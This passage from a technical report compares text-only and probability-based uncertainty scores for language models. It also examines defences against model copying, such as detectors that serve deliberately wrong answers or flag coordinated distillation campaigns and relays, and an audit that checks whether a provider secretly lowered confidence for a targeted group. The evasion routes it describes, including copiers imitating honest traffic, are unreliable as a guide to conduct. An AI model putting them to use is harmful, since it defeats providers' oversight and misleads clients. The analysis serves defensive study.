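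Ou and colleagues list two published methods, ConU and LofreeCP, that apply conformal prediction to text alone. They tested ConU on how well its scores separated right answers from wrong ones, but not on how often its prediction sets contained the right answer.

### The comparison of June 2026

Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on four small open models. They also tested seven of them, all text-only, on the much larger DeepSeek-V3 through its public interface. The tasks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (164 short programming problems). The small models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 answered only directly.

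The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA. EigV, a relative of semantic entropy, compares every pair of sampled answers and computes a kind of count of the groups that need not be a whole number. In the bridge example, the count would be 3 if the three groups had nothing in common, and less if their meanings overlapped.

| Model | Reasoning | Sequence probability | SelfCheckGPT | EigV |
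|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 61.75 | 79.61 | 81.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 59.73 | 83.33 | 83.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 67.62 | 64.96 | 69.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 84.66 | 73.58 | 75.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | – | 47.92 | 57.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 66.71 | 75.26 | 81.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 60.42 | 79.73 | 85.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 69.20 | 81.97 | 84.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 65.42 | 85.14 | 88.17 |

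SelfCheckGPT leads by a wide margin on Llama-3.2-1B and by more on the 3B model, but it trails on both Qwen models when they answer directly. On Qwen3-4B, a client without logprobs loses about nine points even with EigV. Length doesn't explain sequence probability's poor results on the Llama models, because perplexity, which corrects for length, did about as badly.

Across all three tasks, SelfCheckGPT beat sequence probability in four of 12 comparisons without reasoning and nine of 12 with it. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the agreement methods more text to compare, while its varying length and style add noise to token probabilities. On GSM8K with reasoning, SelfCheckGPT reached 90.31% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 66.41% for sequence probability. On Llama-3.2-1B, the two were about equal, with SelfCheckGPT at 57.68% and sequence probability at 59.09%.

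Some of the other comparisons are not very informative. Without reasoning, the small models seem to have solved well under a tenth of the GSM8K problems, so there were few right answers to rank. On HumanEval, both scores were between 42% and 64%, with margins of error of four to six points. A client that asks for code would probably learn more by running it against tests.

EigV and a close relative, Deg, had the best overall ranks in both settings. Those ranks average seven metrics, but two of them, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the area under the risk-coverage curve, measure nearly the same thing. They add up to between 99 and 100 in every row, so the ranking in effect counts that result twice. A client could also start with the simpler NumSet, which counts the groups and was within about one and a half points of EigV in every row.

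The results for DeepSeek-V3 are the most worrying, since it is the closest of the five to the models that clients would pay for. All seven text-only methods had AUROCs between 48% and 58% on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, most reached about 68%, and BSDetector, which combines agreement with the model's own assessment of its answer, reached 80.98%. The study has no probability scores for DeepSeek-V3, so it cannot show whether logprobs would have done better.

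### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model has learned a wrong date, it may give that date every time. SelfCheckGPT then finds perfect consistency, and semantic entropy is 0. Large models may be especially prone to this because they give more consistent answers overall.

Ou and colleagues don't count these errors, but their results for NumSet limit how common they can be. When all the samples fall into one group, NumSet gives the highest confidence it can. A wrong answer of this kind can't rank below any right answer. At best the two tie, and a tie counts as half. If u is the share of wrong answers with unanimous samples, then

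AUROC ≤ (1 − u) + u/2, so u ≤ 2 × (1 − AUROC)

NumSet's AUROC for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA was 87.81% with reasoning, which means the samples all agreed for at most 24% of the model's wrong answers. Without reasoning, the AUROC was 75.70% and the upper limit on that share is 49%. For DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC was 57.18% and the upper limit is 86%.

These are only upper limits. A lower limit requires assuming that NumSet does no worse than chance on questions without unanimous samples. Unanimous samples can then be at most about 14 percentage points (2 × 57.18% − 100%) more common among DeepSeek-V3's right answers than among its wrong ones. For example, if 90% of its right answers had unanimous samples, at least 76% of its wrong ones did too.

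That would make agreement nearly useless for abstention. Suppose such a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and the client accepts only unanimous answers. If the client accepts 675 right answers and about 190 wrong ones, it declines about 135 questions but lowers the error rate only from 25% to 22%.

Ou and colleagues are more optimistic about consistency. They found that larger models were more accurate and had lower average uncertainty, and they conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated, but this doesn't follow from those two averages. A model that repeated its mistakes more consistently would also have lower uncertainty, and it would be worse calibrated.

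Logprobs also fail to expose errors that a model makes consistently. A model that gives a wrong date in 99% of samples assigns it a probability of about 99%, so returning the probability would not help the client detect the error. Checking the answer against a reference work or a separately trained model is more promising, though two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

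### Queries, delay and copying

Stated confidence adds little to the bill, while the sampling methods multiply it. These are the costs with ten samples per question:

| Method | Requests per question | Comparisons | Additional text a copier could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, same request | 1 | None | A number |
| Stated confidence, second request | 2 | None | A number |
| SelfCheckGPT | 11 | 10 | Ten answers |
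| Semantic entropy | 10 | Up to 45 | Nine answers |
| Conformal prediction from counts | 10, after 990 for calibration | Up to 45 | Nine answers, plus the calibration answers |

Ou and colleagues class ConU's computational demands as low because its own calculations are simple, but a client that pays per token must also pay for the samples. Reasoning models raise this cost further, since each sample needs its own reasoning and providers generally charge for it.

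The client can keep the delay short by sending its requests at the same time, because it then waits only for the slowest. It can also sample in stages, continuing to all ten samples only if the first few agree. With answer probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, three samples all agree only 35% of the time, so a client that defers at the first disagreement would defer about two thirds of such questions with three requests.

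Extra samples also give a copier more material. Ten answers of 300 tokens contain 3,000 tokens of text, while one answer with logprobs contains 300 tokens and 300 numbers. Withholding logprobs therefore pushes honest clients to buy more of the kind of text that the distillation campaigns collected. This may make honest traffic harder to tell from copiers' traffic, although it gives copiers nothing new, since they could already buy those samples.

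For short answers, a user can estimate the hidden probabilities by repeating the query, though a precise estimate takes many queries. If a model picks option A 70% of the time, ten samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and 1,000 samples reduce the error to about 1.4.

A provider could sample the answers itself, group them by meaning, weight the groups by their exact probabilities, and return one answer with the semantic entropy. Someone trying to copy the model would then get 300 tokens and one number per query instead of 3,000 tokens.

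### Wrong answers and unfamiliar questions

These results contradict the strongest form of the claim that safe use requires exposed probabilities. On TriviaQA with reasoning, a client with only text could rank the answers of all four small models better than a client that used sequence probability. But without reasoning, probabilities were clearly better on Qwen3-4B, and there is no direct comparison for large models. Sequence probability is also a crude use of logprobs, so a trained rule like the one in *Language Model Cascades* might narrow or close the gap where text did better.

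All these experiments tested whether a score could separate right answers from wrong ones, not familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Agreement among a model's answers can be a misleading sign of familiarity. A model gives many different answers to a familiar request such as naming a French city, and it might invent the same use every time for an unfamiliar drug that doesn't exist.

Ou and colleagues' survey suggests that text is less useful here. Every method it lists for judging uncertainty about the input from a single answer needs access to the model's internals. The text-only methods in that category ask for several answers, and some reword the question to see whether the answer changes. A changed answer can show that the model is sensitive to wording, which may happen with familiar questions too.

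A client can still compare each new question with its own past questions, using a text-embedding model it runs itself. This would flag a medical question sent to a service that normally handles tax returns. But the client can't tell from this comparison whether the provider's model has seen much medical text, because it has access to neither the training data nor the model's features.

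## A hidden detector that answers unfamiliar queries wrongly

A provider that runs an internal detector could use the result to warn the client or to hinder people trying to copy the model. The second use goes back to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019). Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that the known attacks on image classifiers mostly sent photographs unlike the training data. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, detects such photographs and deliberately answers them wrongly.

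### How the defence works

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume that the person copying a model is short of data. Someone who wants to copy a flower classifier but has few flower photographs can query it with other pictures, as the KnockoffNets attack does. Another attack starts from a small set of real examples, 150 in their tests, and repeatedly alters them. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, queries from both attacks had clearly lower MSPs than ordinary test photographs.

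The provider prepares the defence in four steps:

1. Train the main model f with outlier exposure. The model also sees unrelated images during training, and learns to give every class the same probability on them.
2. Choose a threshold τ. An input counts as familiar if its MSP is above τ.
3. Train a second model g, the misinformation model, to be wrong. Its loss is −log(1 − g_y), where g_y is the probability it gives to the right class, so the loss is smallest when that probability is zero.
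4. Return a mixture of the two models' probabilities:

returned vector = (1 − α) f(x) + α g(x)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν (MSP − τ)))

When the main model's MSP is well above τ, α is close to 0 and the client gets the main model's answer. When it is well below τ, α is close to 1 and the client gets the misinformation model's answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the switch as gradual, but they set ν to 1,000. At that value, α falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the MSP rises by less than 0.01, so nearly every reply comes from just one of the two models.

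Raising τ sends more queries from both the copier and honest clients to the misinformation model. (The paper's text says lowering τ does this, but its formulas imply the opposite.) The provider may raise τ as long as accuracy on in-distribution inputs stays above a chosen minimum.

### What it costs the copier and the service

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four image classifiers. In the KnockoffNets tests, the copier sent 50,000 queries and used the same network architecture as the provider, which helps the copier. They report that the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%.

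They also compared Adaptive Misinformation with Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that alters the reply to every query. On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, they tuned both defences so that the service was right about 91.1% of the time. The copy was then right 63.6% of the time under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation, where guessing would give about 6%. But the undefended classifier was right 98.2% of the time, so honest users lost about seven points of accuracy. The figure of under 0.5% describes a milder setting and doesn't apply to this result.

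Prediction Poisoning did worse partly because its altered replies still resembled the true ones. Even when Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened the alterations until the service was always wrong, copies of the Flowers-17 and handwritten-digit classifiers were still about 50% accurate. The misinformation model's replies reveal much less about the main model. When the copier trained on labels instead of probabilities, Adaptive Misinformation was only comparable to Prediction Poisoning or slightly better against the attack that alters real examples.

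### What an honest client receives

The accuracy minimum covers only inputs that resemble the training data, so it excludes an honest client's photograph of a rare variety of flower, or of a common one in bad light. An abstaining system would report that the photograph looked unfamiliar, whereas Adaptive Misinformation treats the query as an attempt to copy the model and returns an answer from a separate model trained to be wrong.

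Accuracy also understates the harm on familiar inputs. Suppose the detector flags ten of 1,000 familiar photographs, five of which the main model would have labelled correctly. Accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, yet all ten clients get an answer designed to be wrong. The other five photographs don't affect accuracy because the main model would have mislabelled them anyway, but any client that checked its MSPs would have seen that they were low and had reason to doubt the labels.

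The client's own check may not help. Suppose the animal classifier has τ at 0.60, its main model's best guess is always "cat", and its misinformation model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.95. For simplicity, the main model gives "rabbit" zero probability and the misinformation model gives "cat" zero. The client accepts answers with an MSP of at least 0.7.

| Main model's MSP | α | Label returned | MSP returned | Client's decision |
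|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.000 | Cat | 0.90 | Accept |
| 0.610 | 0.000 | Cat | 0.61 | Decline |
| 0.602 | 0.119 | Cat | 0.53 | Decline |
| 0.600 | 0.500 | Rabbit | 0.48 | Decline |
| 0.598 | 0.881 | Rabbit | 0.84 | Accept |
| 0.450 | 1.000 | Rabbit | 0.95 | Accept |

Without the defence, the client would accept only the first photograph. With it, the client accepts the last two, and the least familiar photograph gets the highest score in the table.

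This depends on the misinformation model being confident. Its loss penalises only the probability of the right class, so the loss is equally low whether the model assigns nearly all the probability to rabbit or splits it evenly between dog, fox and rabbit. With the even split, the returned MSP would be about 0.33 and the client would decline. Kariyappa and Qureshi don't report how confident the misinformation model is on honest clients' unusual inputs.

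The paper considers a copier who uses the returned MSP to work out which model answered and discards the false replies. Its remedy is to flatten the main model's probabilities or sharpen the misinformation model's until both have the same distribution of MSPs. That would also ruin the honest client's check, because the AUROC of MSP for telling true answers from false ones would drop to 0.5. Entropy or GEN might still separate the answers slightly, but a copier could use those scores too, so the provider would have a reason to match their distributions as well.

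*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) writes the constraint differently, limiting the loss of usefulness over the distribution of legitimate queries, which would include the honest client's badly lit flower. But a provider can enforce that limit only if it has a correctly labelled sample of such queries, and a standard test set usually contains few.

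### Do copiers send unfamiliar queries?

The assumption behind the defence was reasonable for the attacks it was built against. A company with proprietary training data may well face copiers who have nothing similar, and someone with plenty of labelled flower photographs could train their own classifier instead of copying one. However, a copier may have plenty of unlabelled flower photographs and could buy the labels from the service.

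Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested how well a provider can recognise a KnockoffNets copier. They built classifiers for five tasks and had the copier query them with ImageNet photographs. Their detector is a separate network that learns to tell the classifier's training images from ImageNet photographs and can filter queries before they reach the service. The table compares this detector with an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of honest queries.

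| Classifier | Copier's queries flagged by MSP | Copier's queries flagged by filter | Honest queries flagged by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 13% | 63% | 44% |
| CUBS (200 kinds of bird) | 39% | 93% | 7% |
| Diabetic5 (retina scans) | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 96% | 4% |

MSP should do better in Adaptive Misinformation than in these five models, because Adaptive Misinformation uses outlier exposure to train the model to be unsure on unrelated images and the five models had no such training. The filter worked very well for narrow tasks such as traffic signs. It failed on Caltech, where 42% of the class names also appear in ImageNet and many of the copier's photographs therefore showed things the classifier was meant to recognise.

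Even a good detector flags mostly honest clients when copiers are rare. Suppose a service like the CIFAR-10 classifier gets 100,000 queries, of which 1,000 come from a copier. The MSP threshold would flag 330 of the copier's queries and 4,950 from honest clients, so honest clients would get 94% of the deliberately wrong answers. With the filter, the counts would be 960 and 3,960, and honest clients would still get 80% of the wrong answers.

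Detection gets harder if the copier knows what the classifier is for and collects unlabelled photographs of the same kind. Atli and colleagues argue that no method based on spotting OOD inputs could then tell the copier from a customer, and call such a copier "virtually undetectable". They did not test this, but it is hard to see how it could be false if the two sets of photographs have the same distribution. Copiers also have an incentive to find suitable images, because unsuitable ones can produce poor copies. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans to copy the other four classifiers, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

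Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, call the assumption that copiers send OOD queries "increasingly unreliable", because providers now train large models on broad public data and copiers can collect similar data. Their defence serves every client the same ensemble in place of the original model. The ensemble is trained to agree with the original on the training images and to be hard to imitate on cropped, tilted and recoloured versions of them.

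On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the accuracy of a copy made from the returned probabilities from 87.4% to 40.7%, and that of a copy made from labels alone from 84.7% to 71.0%. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%. The defence doesn't single out unfamiliar inputs, but it may still make the answers to them worse. An honest client's tilted or oddly coloured photograph could resemble the altered images on which the ensemble was trained to be hard to imitate. Cheng and colleagues measure usefulness only by accuracy on ordinary test images.

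### Detecting copying from many queries

With language models, a single query is even weaker evidence of distillation. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt like those in the distillation campaigns, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

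Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured the difference. Two detectors that score each query separately had AUROCs of 49.5% and 70.1% on extraction queries, so one was no better than guessing. Their own method judges a window of 1,500 queries together. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the window with past honest traffic using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

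MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within honest traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

The result is near zero if the two sets of queries have the same distribution. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest windows with one another, so it needs no examples of copying. These are the averages over 14 pairings of an attack with honest traffic:

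| Copier's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The test detects copying much better in larger windows. On five of the pairings, when copying made up 5% of a window, the test caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. The test also needs reference traffic that is free of copying. When copying made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference traffic, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

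The low false-alarm rate may not hold in real traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their honest windows from the same datasets they used for calibration, but real users' interests change from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the MMD test on weekly traffic from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases at a setting meant to give 1%.

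Khilar examines what a provider can learn when a campaign uses many accounts connected only by their queries. Honest users also act in groups, as when students ask about the same homework or a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A campaign therefore stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. Khilar's most robust detector looks for accounts whose topics differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction, however small the difference.

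In a final test on 17 weeks of data not used in the design, that detector caught every campaign that used a set of mathematics problems. It caught 50 to 96% of those that hid the problems among ordinary prompts, depending on the setup. The false alarm rate was about 2% or lower. The conditions made detection easier, since the 50 colluding accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in view. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

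The detector can flag honest testing of a model as copying. It fired every time when ten accounts ran a public mathematics benchmark, and about a third of the time when three accounts did.

The hardest case is a relay, which passes on real customers' requests and can keep the replies for training. Khilar cites one from Anthropic's September 2026 report that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If honest groups that behave exactly like a campaign appear in a fraction π of weeks, and the test is allowed false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most α / π of the time. With π at 10% and α at 1%, the limit is 10%. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might show detectable signs, such as many people's conversations mixed in one account.

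In these experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copy at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. But that result comes from one small model and one benchmark, and a relay's supply of natural requests grows with its number of customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also warns that methods based on query patterns may fail against copiers who imitate honest users.

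A detector of this kind judges a group of queries together, so answering the whole group wrongly would be worse than what Adaptive Misinformation does. If a copier sends 75 (5%) of the queries in a 1,500-query window, the other 1,425 honest queries would also get wrong answers. *Caliber* adds noise to flagged accounts' scores, which poses a similar risk to customers whose traffic only looks coordinated.

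These results also weaken the reason for treating unfamiliar queries as hostile. A provider could look for copying in groups of queries and separately check each query for unfamiliarity only for the client's benefit.

### Misleading, refusing and warning

Suppose the provider keeps a detector that judges single queries. It can respond to a flagged query in three ways:

| Response | What the client learns | What the copier learns |
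|---|---|---|
| Mislead | A wrong label, perhaps with a high score | A wrong label, which harms the copy unless the copier spots it |
| Refuse | That the detector flagged the input, but no label | That this query is useless, and roughly what the detector rejects |
| Answer with a warning | The model's best guess, and that it is doubtful | The best guess, and roughly what the detector rejects |

Answering wrongly does the most damage to a copier that can't tell the false labels from the true ones. If the detector flags 80% of 50,000 queries, the copier trains on 40,000 labels from a model built to be wrong. With refusals, the copier would have 10,000 labels, all from the main model, and would need 250,000 queries to collect 50,000. With warnings, it would get all 50,000 labels from the original 50,000 queries.

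Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test refusal, but one of their arguments supports it. They say that a copier who identified and discarded the false replies would still need many more queries, because the main model answers so few of them. A copier who receives refusals is in the same position. Refusing should therefore keep a good part of the protection, at least against copiers who send unfamiliar data, and false replies don't stop the others either. How much accuracy the copy would regain is unknown, but it would be easy to measure with the same attacks.

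An honest client that is refused knows it has no answer and can defer, as the hospitals in MASAI did when the software returned no score. A client that receives a false answer has no reason to look further. Atli and colleagues note that false predictions may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection, where a single wrong "safe" verdict could let an attack through.

A warning helps the client most when the model's best guess is often right, as it may be for a familiar flower in bad light. A warning alone offers almost no protection against copying, but the provider could return it with only the label and withhold the probabilities. Atli and colleagues found that training a copy on labels alone, instead of full probabilities, lowered its accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% for the bird classifier and from 71.1% to 53.6% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The traffic-sign copy barely changed, from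 92.4% to 91.6%.

They link the loss to the number of classes, although the traffic-sign classifier has 43 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. A provider would have to run the attack on its own model to find out how much the labels reveal. If they reveal little, a label with a warning is the best of the three responses for an honest client and poses little risk to the provider. If they reveal a lot, refusing is safer for the provider, and the client still learns that its input was unusual.

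## Abstention decided by the provider, and how it can be checked

A provider can refuse doubtful queries instead of answering them wrongly to mislead copiers. It can base this decision on logits, features or a whole ensemble and still return only a label or a refusal. The four-class animal classifier then has five possible replies, so each reply carries at most 2.3 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for a label alone. A copier gains little from the extra reply and gets no label for the queries the provider refuses.

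However, the client can't rank its photographs by confidence or send only the least confident tenth to a person. It also can't tell from a refusal whether the photograph was of a lorry or of an animal somewhere between a cat and a dog, although it might want to discard the first and review the second.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition, which *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites together with a 1970 sequel. Let e be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining. Answering costs e × E on average, and abstaining costs A whatever the value of e. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when e × E > A, or

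e > A / E

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also gives the lowest average loss over all inputs. If the model's probabilities are accurate, e is 1 − MSP, so the client should abstain when the MSP is below 1 − A / E.

Suppose a person reviews each input on which the model abstains. For a client whose errors each cost 20 times as much as a review, the model should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If a second client's errors cost only four times as much as a review, its threshold is 25%. For an input with a 10% chance of error, answering costs the first client as much as two reviews on average, and the second as much as 0.4 of a review.

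The cost of abstaining should include the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong on 2% of these cases, abstaining costs the first client 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 reviews, and that client's limit rises to 7%. The cost can also differ between inputs, which the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. For example, a hospital might pay more for a review at night than during the day.

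*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't require the exact probability. If A / E is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8. So in principle, a client loses nothing by receiving a refusal instead of a score, as long as the provider applies that client's own limit.

In practice, the provider doesn't know the exact chance of error either. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) stresses that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities. A provider that promises an error limit of 5% therefore has to use labelled test data to find the threshold that meets it, and that threshold may not keep errors within the limit for a client whose data differ from the test data.

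### One threshold for clients with different costs

Suppose two clients send the same 1,000 queries, of which 700 have a 1% chance of error, 150 have 10%, 100 have 20% and 50 have 40%. The strict client considers an error as bad as 20 reviews, and the lenient client considers it as bad as four. The table gives each client's expected total loss, measured in reviews.

| Provider's error limit | Queries answered | Errors | Strict client's cost | Lenient client's cost |
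|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 7 | 440 | 328 |
| 15% | 850 | 22 | 590 | 238 |
| 25% | 950 | 42 | 890 | 218 |
| None | 1,000 | 62 | 1,240 | 248 |

Each client's cost is lowest at the limit that Chow's rule gives for that client. A limit of 25% roughly doubles the strict client's cost. A limit of 5% costs the lenient client more than if the provider never refused, because the client pays for 300 reviews to avoid 55 errors. If the provider returned its best guess with a warning, the lenient client could ignore the warnings, and its cost would be 248.

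A single limit also works poorly when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a clinic considers a missed cancer as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm as bad as four. It should clear a patient when the chance of cancer is below 1%, flag one when it is above 75%, and review the rest. A provider that refused whenever the MSP was below 0.95 would instead clear patients with a 4% chance of cancer and not flag those with an 80% chance.

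### Why adjustable thresholds reveal the score

The provider could let clients send a threshold with each query. An honest client that sends each photograph once learns only whether its score passed. But a client that sends the same photograph with different thresholds can close in on the score. For the cat photograph, whose MSP is 0.831, the replies would be:

| Threshold | Reply | What the client now knows about the MSP |
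|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cat | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Cat | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | Refusal | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | Cat | 0.8125 to 0.875 |
| 0.84375 | Refusal | 0.8125 to 0.84375 |

Each query halves the range of possible scores, so ten queries locate the score to within 0.001 and 14 to within 0.0001. With two classes, four decimal places are enough for Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which copies a logistic regression model. Copying a model with 100 inputs would take 101 such probabilities, or about 1,400 queries at 14 each. With more classes, the method reveals only the largest probability, which is less useful for copying the model.

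The provider could refuse to evaluate the same input at a second threshold, but the client could get around this by sending near-duplicates or using several accounts. Even one fixed threshold reveals a little about the score, because a copier can alter an input in small steps until the answer turns into a refusal, and at that point the score must be almost equal to the threshold.

Offering a few fixed operating points is a reasonable compromise. If the provider offers error limits of 5% and 25%, both clients in the earlier example get their best result. A client for whom each error costs as much as eight reviews would prefer a limit of 12.5%, at a total cost of 326. With the 5% limit, its total cost would be 356, or 9% more. Repeating a query, however often, reveals only which of three ranges the score falls in, which adds at most 1.6 bits to the label.

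A provider that offers fixed points is in effect rounding the score in uneven steps, as MASAI's software did with its ten risk levels. The provider can place the steps where clients need them. For example, limits of 1%, 5% and 25% put two of the three thresholds above an MSP of 0.9. Rounding to one decimal would turn both 0.96 and 0.999 into 1.0, so clients couldn't distinguish them.

### Reasons to check the refusals

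A client that sees only that a query was refused can't tell whether the provider applied the agreed limit to its model's real confidence. The provider might have secretly switched to a cheaper model, or it might want some people's queries to fail. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its accuracy almost unchanged. A lender could use this to send unwanted applicants to a slow manual review without formally rejecting them.

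An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this. Comparing refusal rates would show a difference between groups, but the lender could reply that one group is harder to predict. The model's calibration is better evidence. If the model assigns 35% confidence to its predictions for a group's applications and 92% of those predictions are right, its confidence is far too low.

A client could look for such a gap by asking the provider for the labels of some refused queries. If the limit is 25% and 184 of 200 such labels are correct, most of the refusals were probably unjustified. The client would need the true answers, though, and the provider could take the 200 labels from a different model.

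### How Confidential Guardian works

Confidential Guardian prevents that substitution with two cryptographic tools. A commitment fixes a hidden value so that its owner can't change it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince someone else that a statement about the hidden value is true without revealing anything more. The provider commits to its model and then proves to an auditor that the model is well calibrated.

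The auditor supplies a reference dataset with correct labels, and the two parties go through these steps:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights.
2. For each reference input, it proves that the committed model produces certain probabilities, which stay hidden. The largest is the confidence.
3. It sorts the inputs into bins by confidence, for example 0.3 to 0.4. For each bin it keeps three hidden totals: the number of inputs, the sum of their confidences and the number of correct predictions.
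4. It proves whether every bin's accuracy is within a public limit α of its average confidence.
5. It reveals a single result, pass or fail.

For a bin with n inputs, the check in step 4 is

|number correct − sum of confidences| ≤ α × n

The provider must not be able to alter the hidden numbers along the way. For each number x, the provider holds x and a tag M, while the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ, such that

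M = K + Δ × x

With K = 5, Δ = 7 and x = 3, the tag is 26. To claim that x is 4, the provider would need the tag 33, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum of the two numbers, so the totals in step 3 take little computation. Proving that the model produced the probabilities takes most of the computation.

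The test checks each bin separately because the expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of inputs, so it can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants get a confidence of 0.94, and the model is correct for 893 of them, or 94%. The other 50 get 0.35, and the model is correct for 46 of them, or 92%. The confidence in the second bin is too low by 0.57, but that bin holds 5% of the applicants, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.57, or about 0.03.

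### What the experiments found

Rabanser and colleagues trained models on five datasets and lowered each model's confidence for one group. The group was willow trees in CIFAR-100, where the model sorted photographs into 20 broad classes, and white men in UTKFace, where it estimated people's ages from photographs. The other datasets were artificial points from three overlapping clusters (Gaussian), loan repayments (Credit) and incomes (Adult). Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset.

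| Dataset | Reference inputs | Share in the affected group | ECE before | ECE after | Error in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 420 | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 9,000 | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 9,769 | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

The affected bin stands out in every dataset, though much less clearly in Credit and Adult than in the others. Smaller reductions in confidence produced smaller errors, and in the mildest versions the affected bin was off by 0.04 to 0.12. But these mild reductions are also less useful to a dishonest provider, because the group's scores overlap with everyone else's.

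The CIFAR-100 result may make detection look easier than it is. Changing the confidence of 1% of the photographs can raise ECE by at most 0.02, but ECE rose by 0.116, so the model's confidence on other photographs must have changed too. A more careful provider might avoid that side effect.

The resources the protocol needs depend mainly on the size of the model. Rabanser and colleagues ran both sides of the protocol on one laptop, and they estimated the figures for the two image datasets instead of measuring them. The totals below are their figures per input multiplied by the size of the reference dataset.

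| Dataset | Time per input | Data sent per input | Total time | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| Credit | 0.42 s | 2.8 MB | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 0.73 s | 4.8 MB | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | Under 333 s | Under 1.27 GB | Up to 39 days | Up to 13 TB |

Auditing a small model for tabular data is practical. For image classifiers, Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference inputs. The provider would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model, even if the only change was to store the same weights at lower precision.

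### Honest models that fail

A model can be badly calibrated even if its provider is honest, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation. How often models from honest providers would fail depends on the tolerance, α. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since even carefully calibrated models have some error.

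That range is too strict for the bin-by-bin test. The error in a model's worst bin is always at least as large as its ECE, which is an average over the bins. With α at 0.03, the honest Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models would all fail, although the researchers had calibrated them beforehand. With α at 0.08, all five altered models in the first table would fail. The honest ones might pass, but the published tables don't give the error in their worst bins.

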